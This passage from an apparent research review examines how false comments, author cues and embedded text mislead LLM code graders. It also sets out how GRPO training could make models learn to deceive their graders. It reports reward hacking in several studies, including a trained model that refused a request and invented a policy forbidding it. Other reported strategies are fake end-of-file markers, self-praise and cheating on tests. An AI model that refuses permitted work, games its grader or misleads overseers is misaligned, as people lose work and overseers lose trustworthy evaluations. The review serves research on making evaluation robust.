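Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested how eight models respond to information about the code's author and history. Like Alexopoulos and colleagues, they kept the code fixed and changed only the prompt around it. They used three kinds of cue, each with a reassuring and an alarming version:

- **Author:** a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, or a newly hired junior developer.
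- **Consequences:** the delays that false alarms cause, or the damage from a missed vulnerability.
- **Earlier verdict:** an automated analysis that had marked the code safe, or one that had marked it vulnerable.

The table shows the percentage of 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples that each model flagged with the alarming version, minus the percentage it flagged with the reassuring one.

| Model | Author | Consequences | Earlier verdict |
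|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

The three commercial models hardly reacted to the author, but they all reacted to the stated consequences. A model that resists one kind of cue may therefore still respond to another.

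Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a small average effect of authorship because its 27 changed verdicts nearly cancelled out, with 12 in the expected direction and 15 in the other. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects of authorship, but random variation could produce the same pattern.

The cues did not help the models tell vulnerable code from benign code. When a cue made a model flag more of the vulnerable samples, the model also flagged more of their 435 benign counterparts, by almost exactly the same amount. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the models used the context as a shortcut. They argue that false alarms should not have risen if an alarming cue had led a model to inspect the code more closely.

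That argument isn't conclusive. Only about half of the samples the models flagged were vulnerable, roughly the same share as in the whole set, so the models could barely tell vulnerable samples from the rest. A reviewer that can barely tell them apart has little except the context to go on, and the calculation above would then raise or lower its suspicion of both groups equally.

Other findings are harder to explain as sensible use of information. For most of the open models, a record of writing efficient code changed verdicts more than a record in security did. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer samples when told that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable. The security-engineer prompt led it to flag nine vulnerable samples it had passed under both the neutral and junior-developer prompts, but it clearly identified the real flaw in only two.

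A careful reader should also discount information that the author could have forged. In a simulated review tool, Shahriar and colleagues put similar cues into forged pull request details, which suppressed up to 97% of the detections a model had made without the cues.

The results by type of flaw fit the idea that context matters most when the code provides weak evidence. Shahriar and colleagues divided 14 common types of flaw into those with a recognizable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, and those that require following the program's state, such as division by zero. Cues about the author changed detection by an average of 8.6 points for the recognizable flaws and 17.0 points for the others. Cues about earlier verdicts changed it by 10.5 and 16.8 points. But stated consequences affected both groups about equally (24.8 and 25.7 points), so a recognizable pattern doesn't protect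 against every cue.

### Losing track of what the code does

In the cases so far, the grader read the code correctly and then weighed the context. CodeCrash, a benchmark by Lam and colleagues, shows that false text can also disrupt how a model reads the code. Its main task is to predict what a Python program will return for a given input. It has 800 questions about short programs written by a model and 479 about human solutions to programming problems.

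The researchers removed the existing comments and then altered the programs without changing the answers. The structural changes replaced meaningful names with generic ones, complicated the conditions and added unused code. Other versions contained comments that contradicted the code, similar messages in print statements, or a plausible but wrong hint about the answer. The table shows the average drop in score for 17 models, as a percentage of their original scores.

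| Change | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| All structural changes together | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| False hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |

The headline loss of 23.2% is a weighted average of the first column, with structural changes given half the weight. The loss is relative, so a model that was 60% correct would fall to about 46%. False comments alone caused a loss of about the same size.

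Reasoning step by step helped most models, but not equally. It reduced the loss caused by false comments from 19.3% to 5.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 37.4% to 35.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. Larger models in the same family also tended to lose less. One likely reason is that a model has to be good at tracing code before tracing can protect it from false comments.

Models don't score lower simply because they decide to trust false comments. Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments, which made almost no difference when the models answered directly. On the human-written programs, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% without false comments, 39.7% with them, and 41.8% with them and the instruction. When it reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its score with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still well below the 92.1% it scored without them.

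Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. These models answered at least 93% of the unaltered questions correctly. False comments lowered their scores by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. False hints hardly affected the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, but they made both models write about two to three times as much reasoning. More reasoning made o3-mini more susceptible to false hints, which lowered its score on the human-written programs by 20 points at its low reasoning setting and 28 at its high one.

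On four of the 479 human-written questions, a false hint led QwQ-32B to write more than 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues describe one case in which the model worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint contradicted it, and tried to prove the hint correct. It then rechecked its work again and again, and finally repeated "Hmm" thousands of times. A grader that did this might never return a verdict.

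Predicting outputs is a different task from grading, and the effect of false comments depends on the task. When the models had to find an input that would produce a given output, false comments did no harm on average. That task can have many correct answers, and the comments sometimes led the models to an easy one.

Confusion also can't explain every effect on graders. In Moon and colleagues' worked examples, a bare claim that the code was correct changed the verdict even though the grader's reasoning was sound.

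Adding more comments also had different effects in different settings. More false comments made the Qwen models in CodeCrash less accurate, but 1,000 notices made most of Cloudflare's models more likely to call a script malicious. This would make sense if a model looking for malware treats the notices as evidence about the author, as in the example of the hostile author, while the author is irrelevant to predicting an output.

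### How the experiments differ

The next table compares five studies that added false text to code.

| Study | Task | Added text | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | Judge contest programs correct or incorrect | Fixed two-word claim | Six, from 2024 and early 2025 | False approvals rose 8 to 25 points |
| Lam and colleagues | Predict a program's output | Fixed false comments | 17, mostly from 2024 | Scores fell 24% when answering directly |
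| Thornton | Find vulnerabilities | Fixed false clearance | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | No significant change |
| Cloudflare | Judge scripts malicious or benign | 20 fixed notices | Seven, unnamed | Average detection went from 68% to 67% |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Judge functions vulnerable or safe | One fixed comment | Four detectors, built on small or older models | 3% to 17% of detections lost |
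| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | The same | Comments adapted to the detector | The same | 91% to 100% of detections lost |

The last two rows come closest to differing in only one way, but comparing them exaggerates the value of adapting the comment. The fixed comment had one chance to change each verdict, while the adaptive attacker could try up to 60 comments. Some verdicts also change by chance. One detector flagged 105 of the 125 unaltered functions in one run and 98 in another. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, at least one of 60 attempts would succeed 95% of the time.

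A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt with a plain comment. The fixed comment changed 39 of 438 correct detections, or 9%. Comments written in response to the detector's explanation changed 32%. Tailoring therefore seems to matter even without extra attempts, although the tailored comments could also be longer.

The design of the reviewing system can help an attacker too. One of the four detectors stages a debate in which one agent looks for flaws and another defends the code. Adapted comments beat it every time. In 30% of those cases, the first agent still reported the flaw, but the defending agent used the comment to rebut the report and won. Another detector looks up similar past vulnerabilities before deciding. In half of its failures, the comment changed which vulnerabilities it found.

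Thornton's null result may come partly from using flaws that static analysis can find, since the results by flaw type suggest that recognizable flaws are harder to hide. But Wu and Nita-Rotaru also chose a type of flaw that static analysis can detect, and their adapted comments hid most examples. In these flaws, the code uses a pointer that may be null (pointing to nothing). Whether it is ever null can depend on code that the detector doesn't see, so a false claim about that code is hard to disprove. This can't fully explain the difference between the two results, because some of Thornton's comments also claimed that another system blocked the danger, and they had no measurable effect.

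Thornton also argues that resistance doesn't depend on how good a reviewer is. The open models missed far more flaws than the commercial ones, but false clearances didn't affect them more. However, the test included no secure programs, so these detection rates don't show how well a model distinguishes good code from bad. In the study by Moon and colleagues, false approvals rose most for the smaller Llama, which was the worst at this, and least for GPT-4o-mini, which was also weak. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of cues in the prompt varied with problem difficulty, which again suggests that accuracy on the particular problem matters more than a model's overall score.

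Newer models resist some kinds of text better, as the Wharton experiment on hidden instructions showed. In CodeCrash, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lost 16% of its score, while Llama 3.1 of the same size lost 20%. The newer model was also more accurate to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show whether it reads code better or relies less on text.

File length could matter if flaws are harder to find in long files, because a model that hasn't found the flaw has less evidence to weigh against a comment. Cloudflare's scripts were often far longer than Thornton's programs, but neither study tested the same flaw and comment in both a short file and a long one.

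The answer format may also matter, since Thornton's reviewers could list a flaw without having to reject the code. None of these studies used the same code and comments to compare listing flaws with giving a verdict.

### Is reviewing code more robust than writing it?

Thornton proposes that comments influence a model much less when it is looking for faults than when it is writing code. The main evidence is an earlier attack, HACKODE, which used comments to make models write vulnerable code and succeeded 75.9% of the time. Thornton's own comments had no significant effect on detection. The suggested reason is that comments directly guide the code a model writes, whereas a reviewer already has the finished code and can check the comment against it.

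This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because HACKODE and Thornton's experiment used different attacks and measured different outcomes. An attack on code generation succeeds if the model writes vulnerable code, while Thornton counted how many more flaws the reviewers missed. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's adapted comments succeeded more often against detectors than HACKODE did against code generators, which is the opposite of what the proposal predicts. That comparison is no fairer, since those detectors ran on small or older models and the attacker had many attempts.

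Thornton similarly argues that a vulnerability is either present or absent, while the quality of a scientific paper is partly a matter of opinion. In scientific peer review, hidden instructions have succeeded up to 100% of the time. But a contest program is also either right or wrong, and a two-word comment still changed many verdicts, so a definite right answer protects a grader only if the grader can work it out.

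A direct test would have the same model complete an unfinished function containing a false comment and, separately, review a finished but flawed version with the same comment. Repeating both tasks without the comment would let researchers compare how much it raised the rate of flawed code written with how much it raised the rate of flaws missed.

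## How could training against a grader teach a model to mislead it?

Training against a grader can unintentionally make misleading comments more common, but only if the model sometimes writes one by chance and the grader scores it above the alternatives.

### One training step

A common training method is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the grader scores each one, and the training software converts each score into an advantage:

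advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem and all eight are wrong. One has a comment falsely claiming that the code handles every case. The grader approves that solution, which scores 1, and rejects the other seven, which score 0. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The approved solution therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others has about −0.38.

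The exact numbers depend on the version of GRPO. Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it calculates the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.875 and −0.125. In each case, the advantage of the solution with the false comment is seven times the size of each other solution's and has the opposite sign.

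GRPO credits the whole answer for an approval, including the parts that did nothing to earn it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the bug and the variable names along with the comment. But bugs and names differ from problem to problem, while the same comment can appear repeatedly with approved solutions, so over many updates the policy learns the comment.

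The comment can be true at first. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, a two-word claim of correctness made graders accept more correct programs and more wrong ones. A policy could learn to add the claim to correct solutions and then keep adding it when its code is wrong, even if it can't tell which solutions are wrong.

A model can learn to mislead a grader without intending to, but it may also come to reason about the exploit during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a measure of such reasoning crossed its threshold at about step 103, roughly 60 steps before sustained reward hacking began.

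### Finding a rare comment

Training can reinforce only what the policy writes. Suppose a comment that misleads the grader appears once in 10,000 samples, and each training step uses 8,192 samples, the batch size Liu and colleagues used (1,024 prompts with eight answers each). The probability that a step contains at least one such comment is 1 − 0.9999^8,192, or about 56%. Over five steps it is about 98%, if the comment's frequency stays the same.

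The grader also has to approve the solution. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates exposure to a loophole by multiplying how often the policy produces the text by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. If the grader approved half of the solutions containing the rare comment, a training step would contain 0.41 rewarded examples on average, with about a 34% chance of at least one.

A comment with a smaller effect takes longer to stand out. If it raised false approvals from 40% to 51%, about half the incorrect solutions carrying it would still be rejected. The 11-point difference would take roughly 80 examples to reach two standard errors, or about 100 steps at 0.82 examples per step. Until then, chance could make the comment more or less common.

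Once a comment starts to spread, it can spread quickly. If it appears in one in 10,000 samples, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight samples contain it. If it appears in 10% of samples, 57% of groups contain it, so training has far more opportunities to reinforce it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes this feedback mathematically. As wrong answers make up a larger share of the accepted ones, they contribute more to the next update, although other effects of training can outweigh this.

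If every solution in a group eventually has the comment and the grader approves them all, their scores are equal, so every advantage is zero. Training on that group then stops reinforcing the comment but doesn't remove it.

*Steering RL Training*, a project from December 2025, shows that training can make a rare exploit common. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where its code could replace the function that tested it. Before training, the model exploited this flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of samples. In every run without a countermeasure, the exploit became more common than correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models used it 79% of the time in evaluation. The result shows how a model can discover an exploit during training, but this exploit targeted an execution test, so the result doesn't show that a model will find comments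 that mislead an LLM grader.

Other results show that models don't automatically learn to exploit flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit flaws in coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 training runs and found that policies that exploited a flaw more often at the start didn't necessarily get to exploiting it in half their samples sooner. Policies got there sooner with more samples per prompt, and the order of the problems and the learning rate also mattered.

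### What decides whether it spreads

Four conditions favour the spread of a misleading comment:

- The policy sometimes writes it.
- The grader rewards it reliably enough for the gain to stand out from chance.
- Honest solutions that earn the same score are harder to find.
- Nothing else in training penalizes it enough to cancel the gain.

Difficulty matters because GRPO compares each solution with the others in its group. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight when the grader gives each solution either 1 or 0.

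| Solutions approved | Advantage of each approved solution | Advantage of each rejected solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When the policy can't solve a problem, a wrong solution with a misleading comment may be the only one the grader approves, and so get the largest possible advantage. On an easy problem, the same kind of solution gets no more reward than the many correct ones sampled with it. Misleading comments can therefore spread most when the policy trains on problems far beyond its ability.

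A penalty can stop misleading comments from spreading, but only if it is large enough. Suppose the grader gives every solution with a misleading comment a score of 1, and a second check catches 70% of them and cuts their score to 0. These solutions still average 0.3. If the policy's other attempts at the same problems average 0.1, training continues to favour the comment. *Steering RL Training* describes a run that failed in a similar way, because the exploit still scored above average after the penalties.

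Many training set-ups also penalize the policy for moving away from the original model, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. If the policy went from writing a comment once in 10,000 samples to always writing it, and nothing else changed, the divergence would be ln 10,000, or about 9.2. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the policy would lose about 0.09 points per answer, while an approval earns 1. A penalty this small would slow the change but might not prevent it. In practice, Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking, while Ackermann and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the damage in a mathematics task.

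### Confident documentation before explicit orders

The policy may learn a mild habit of writing confident comments before it learns to give the grader instructions. Models already write comments and docstrings, some of which sound more certain than others. Embedded instructions are much rarer in ordinary code, so training has fewer chances to reinforce them.

Suppose 10% of wrong solutions have unusually confident documentation, which raises their approval rate by 5 percentage points. In a training step with 8,192 wrong solutions, about 819 have such documentation, which produces about 41 extra approvals. An embedded instruction that always secures approval but appears only once in 10,000 samples produces at most 0.8 on average. The confident documentation therefore has about 50 times as much influence on training at first. A KL penalty also discourages it less, because raising its frequency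 from 10% to 100% adds a divergence of only 2.3 nats, compared with 9.2 for making the instruction equally common.

Confident documentation may also be more common in correct solutions, for example because the policy documents its code better when it understands the problem. Training would then reinforce the documentation along with the correct code, even if the grader ignored comments.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how such associations affect discovery. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions and health questions, and gave a bonus to answers with one chosen feature. The table's last column compares the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

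| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Explicit self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| General instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| General instructions | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| General instructions | Explicit self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

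In both tasks, the policy found features sooner when they were more closely associated with success. It took longest to find self-praise, even though the model could produce it 95% of the time when asked. In two other runs, the policy never exploited the rewarded feature, which the researchers attribute to its rarity.

This supports the idea that subtle features come first, but the evidence is limited. Each task had only three successful runs, and if the order were random, both sets would line up this way about one time in 36. None of the tasks involved code, and none of the features was an instruction to the grader.

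An early habit of writing assurances could affect what the policy learns later, because it may make the policy more likely to produce a stronger assurance by chance. But if mild assurances already win most approvals, stronger ones can't raise the approval rate much.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Before LLM graders became common, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the gap between a learned score and true quality. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. Both scores rose at first. With further optimization, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell.

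Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For reinforcement learning, the gain was *d*(α − β log *d*), where α reflects the early improvement and β the later loss. Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results, but they didn't remove this pattern of improvement followed by loss.

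Random errors in the smaller reward model don't fully explain the fall. If its score were the gold score plus simple independent noise, the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly. The language models may also have moved towards answers that the smaller model systematically overrated. A solution with a misleading comment would be one such answer, but a fall in quality doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to mislead its grader.

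*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how much optimization a learned reward model can support. It finds that the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of human or simulated comparisons used to train the model, so ten times as much data would support only about 2.3 more units of divergence. This result doesn't transfer directly to a general-purpose LLM that grades from a prompt, because the LLM's judgment doesn't come from a single set of comparisons.

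The same pattern can occur with approvals. Suppose a grader's approval rate rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of approved solutions that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%. Correct approved solutions fall from 40% to 36% of all samples, even though the training score improves. Moya and colleagues prove that if the grader's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness, no monitor can tell from the training record whether any approved answers are wrong. Gao and colleagues could see the fall in their own experiments only because they had a second score.

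### Selecting answers without training

A developer can also use a grader to choose among answers without training the model. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In the first example, best-of-eight would keep the wrong solution with the false comment, just as GRPO would reinforce it. But the weights would stay the same, so the model would be no more likely to write the comment next time.

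Best-of-*n* selection can multiply a comment's frequency by at most *n*. If the comment appears once in 10,000 samples, best-of-eight selection can put it in at most about 0.08% of final answers, whereas training could put it in nearly all of them. Very large values of *n* remove this protection. Gao and colleagues tested *n* up to 60,000, at which a one-in-10,000 comment would almost always be among the candidates. They found that selection could also raise the learned score while lowering the gold score.

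Replacing the grader fixes the problem immediately in best-of-*n* selection, but a model trained against the grader may keep writing the comment for other graders and for human readers. Best-of-*n* selection carries the same risk if developers train on the selected answers, because the model then learns from whatever the grader preferred.

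## Have models trained against graders learned to mislead them?

Yes, but the clearest cases are outside code. In two experiments, models that answered general requests or factual questions learned, without being prompted to, to write text that made LLM graders approve bad answers. One of these models learned to refuse a request, invent a rule that forbade it and praise its own refusal.

There seems to be no published training run in which a model learned to write code comments aimed at its grader. The closest result in code comes from a model that cheated on its tests. When an LLM judge penalized the cheating, the model added more explanations to its cheating code, and the judge was slightly worse at catching the answers that included explanations.

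### A refusal with an invented policy

Liu and colleagues tested whether graders that reason before scoring train better models. Their "gold-standard" grader, OpenAI's large open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 models as graders. Some of the small graders gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the large grader's reasoning before scoring.

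Each small judge then supplied the reward for training other models on about 117,000 general requests. The large judge, which played no part in that training, scored the trained models on 1,000 held-out requests to check whether a rising training score reflected better answers.

Models trained against judges that scored immediately eventually received almost the maximum score from their own judge, while the scores the large judge gave them fell. Gao and colleagues had found a similar pattern with reward models. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the large judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

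When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that this apparent success was false. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The trained Llama 3.1 8B model replied that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It then added a marker indicating the end of its response, a note saying that the response had correctly refused, and an invented policy that banned essays, word counts and questions about habits. The large judge treated the policy as real, reported finding no adversarial content, and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 answers they inspected.

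The invented policy works as an embedded instruction, like a false announcement that the rubric has changed. The note praising the refusal is a persuasive claim. The model therefore learned to write both kinds of text and used them together.

The strategy also worked on a grader from outside the experiment. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each model's answers, after an adjustment for style.

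| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that scores answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |

The model that invented policies therefore won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5. It did much worse on the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems.

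The second row of the table comes from a separate run in which the judge chose between two answers. The model trained in this run learned a different strategy, which worked on both sets. It wrote false end-of-file markers, repeatedly praised its answer, and added requirements to the user's request that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, which biased it towards the trained model's answer. The scores don't separate software questions from the others, so they don't show how well the strategy worked on code.

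Nobody prompted either model to do this or trained it on examples. Models in preliminary runs had produced similar text, so Liu and colleagues tried to prevent it by telling the judges to check for it and to treat any answer that contained it as very poor.

It is less clear how often training would produce such text. Two Qwen models that Liu and colleagues trained with the same kind of judge didn't reach the same level on the benchmark. Models trained against small judges that had not imitated the large judge's reasoning scored well only with those small judges. Judges that did imitate it may have inherited some of the large judge's weaknesses, which would explain why text that misled them also misled the large judge. That doesn't explain the success against GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training, though OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and the large judge.

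### One run in sixteen

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a smaller, accidental case. Su trained four models, each with four different mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. GPT-4o graded some or all of the answers in 12 of those runs. For factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, it compared each answer with a reference answer.

In one run, Su trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, but after about 400 steps it began to score far higher on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions. GPT-4o's approval rate rose from about 5% to about 95% during training, but it was 31.3% on a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training. Su uses the lower figure for the analysis and does not explain the difference. The table compares GPT-4o's verdicts on that sample with the results of a simple search for the reference answer.

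| Model | GPT-4o judged correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The search accepts any answer that contains the main words of the reference, so it will misclassify some answers. Those errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points that appears in only one model. Random variation in grading can't explain it either, because when Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times, its approval rate stayed between 32% and 34%.

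The model's answers had become longer, with more headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA questions, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Su attributes the higher scores to formatting, but 55% of the answers also had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in other runs. Such a section can add false support for an answer, so the model may have learned to persuade through content as well as formatting.

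To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o and GPT-5 separately rewrite answers with headings and bullet points while keeping the content the same. GPT-4o then regraded each version.

| Answers | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| HotpotQA-only model, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
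| HotpotQA-only model, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Rewriting raised the original model's scores by 7 to 15 points. It slightly lowered the trained model's scores in three of four comparisons, which suggests that the trained model already had most of the benefit. In the fourth, GPT-4o's rewriting raised the trained model's SimpleQA score by 10 points, which doesn't fit that explanation.

In this test, a rewriter that can answer the question correctly may fix a mistake despite its instructions, and Su doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the reference answer. Even if formatting caused the whole rise, it would account for only about half of the 26-point difference between the original and trained models on SimpleQA.

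Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one, trained many more models and did not see the behaviour again. The new prompt may be harder to exploit, but the behaviour was rare under the old one, appearing in one of the 12 runs that GPT-4o graded. At that rate, another 12 runs with the old prompt would show no case about 35% of the time. Su doesn't say how many later runs there were.

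A learned exploit does not have to look persuasive to a person. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run on reasoning problems that collapsed because the model began to write only short openings, such as "Solution", with no reasoning. The researchers had not intended this, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded these responses even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

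### False claims that researchers planted

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* shows what happens when researchers make misleading text more common before training starts. The model answered mathematics problems, and the researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that graders sometimes accept, including false claims of correctness and instructions to the grader. These made up only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the original 1.5-billion-parameter model.

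In the main experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on data that contained all 14 of these patterns. It then learned to exploit the grader in 12 of 33 runs, always on the harder problems. The behaviour was not spontaneous, because in four runs that started without planted examples, the model learned none of the patterns in 300 steps. But the researchers did not choose which pattern the model would end up using, so the 33 runs show which kinds of text training favours.

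In two further runs, the researchers planted both a false statement that the answer was correct and a fake system message telling the grader to approve. Before training, the model wrote the fake message slightly more often, but the false statement spread first in both runs because the grader accepted it about three times as often. A persuasive claim can therefore spread before an embedded instruction during training, at least with this small grader, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct.

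### Code that convinced people

The best-known study of this problem in code, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), is about human evaluators. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on programming problems and on questions about long stories. They did not tell the models to mislead anyone, but they reported that training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making them better at the tasks.

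In the programming experiment, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and no grader read the code during training. When people evaluated the programs afterwards, mistakes were harder to spot in the trained model's programs because they tended to be denser and more complex. The experiment shows that a weak reward can make code more misleading, but it doesn't show a model learning to influence the grader that rewards it.

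Other researchers later inspected the study's code and found that it cut off long inputs, so about 35% of the programming prompts were missing part of the problem or its tests. It also limited answers to 384 tokens. A model that can't see the whole problem may write complicated code to cover every possibility, and a tight length limit rewards dense code. Either could explain some of the result, but the critics did not rerun the programming experiment.

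The critics reran one of the experiments on stories. In the original version, about 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model wasn't given the story. The critics gave the full stories to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts. Accuracy then rose above 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

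When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the reward hacking did not return, so the shortening alone doesn't explain the original result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have limited information too. The critique weakens the evidence from the story questions and leaves the programming result uncertain, but not refuted.

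### Broken code that a judge approved

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) revisits an earlier study of models trained to write code for an LLM judge. That study trained two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, one rewarded by execution tests and the other by a strong LLM judge. Fetanat cites no publication for it, though the name of the released code suggests the project was called EvoRobust. Fetanat had access to the trained models and to 32 saved answers from each model to each of 421 short Python problems.

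Fetanat generated 128 new answers to each problem with all three models. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct then judged each answer by comparing it with a reference solution, without running the code. The table also shows how often Python could not parse the code and therefore could not run it.

| Model | Unparseable code, original answers | Unparseable code, new answers | New answers the judge approved | New answers that passed the tests |
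|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.4% | 0.4% | 84.1% | 33.7% |
| Test-trained | 0.4% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 12.4% |
| Judge-trained | 0.4% | 66.9% | 68.1% | 11.4% |

The judge approved 60.6% of the judge-trained model's unparseable answers. More than half of the answers it approved from that model were code that could not run. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved at least one answer on 96.4% of the problems, while at least one answer passed the tests on only 28.3%.

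The test pass rates are somewhat too low because many problem statements omitted the function name that the tests called. When Fetanat supplied the names to the original model, the share of these problems it solved within 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. The missing names can't explain the unparseable code, which wouldn't run under any function name.

Fetanat does not conclude from this that the model learned to get broken code past its judge. The test-trained model's code was almost as badly broken, even though code that can't run never passes a test. The original answers from both trained models also parsed almost every time, so the damage seems to have appeared between the two sets of answers. Corrupted model files or a change in the software that loaded them could have caused it, but the records are too incomplete to tell.

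Other results suggest that the judge simply overlooked the errors, nearly all of which were extra or mismatched closing brackets. The judge approved unparseable answers at almost the same rate for the test-trained model (59.3%) as for the judge-trained one (60.6%). When Fetanat added a single extra bracket to answers from the original model, which had never trained against a judge, the judge approved a similar share (60.2%).

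The judge-trained model also didn't win approval by adding explanations outside the code. Only 222 of its 53,888 answers had more than 40 characters of such text. Among its unparseable answers, the judge approved 31.0% of those with that much text and 60.7% of those without it. The prompt told the model to be concise and write nothing after the code, which would have discouraged explanations. Fetanat doesn't report on comments inside the code, so we can't tell from the replay whether training against the judge changed them.

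### Explanations added to cheating code

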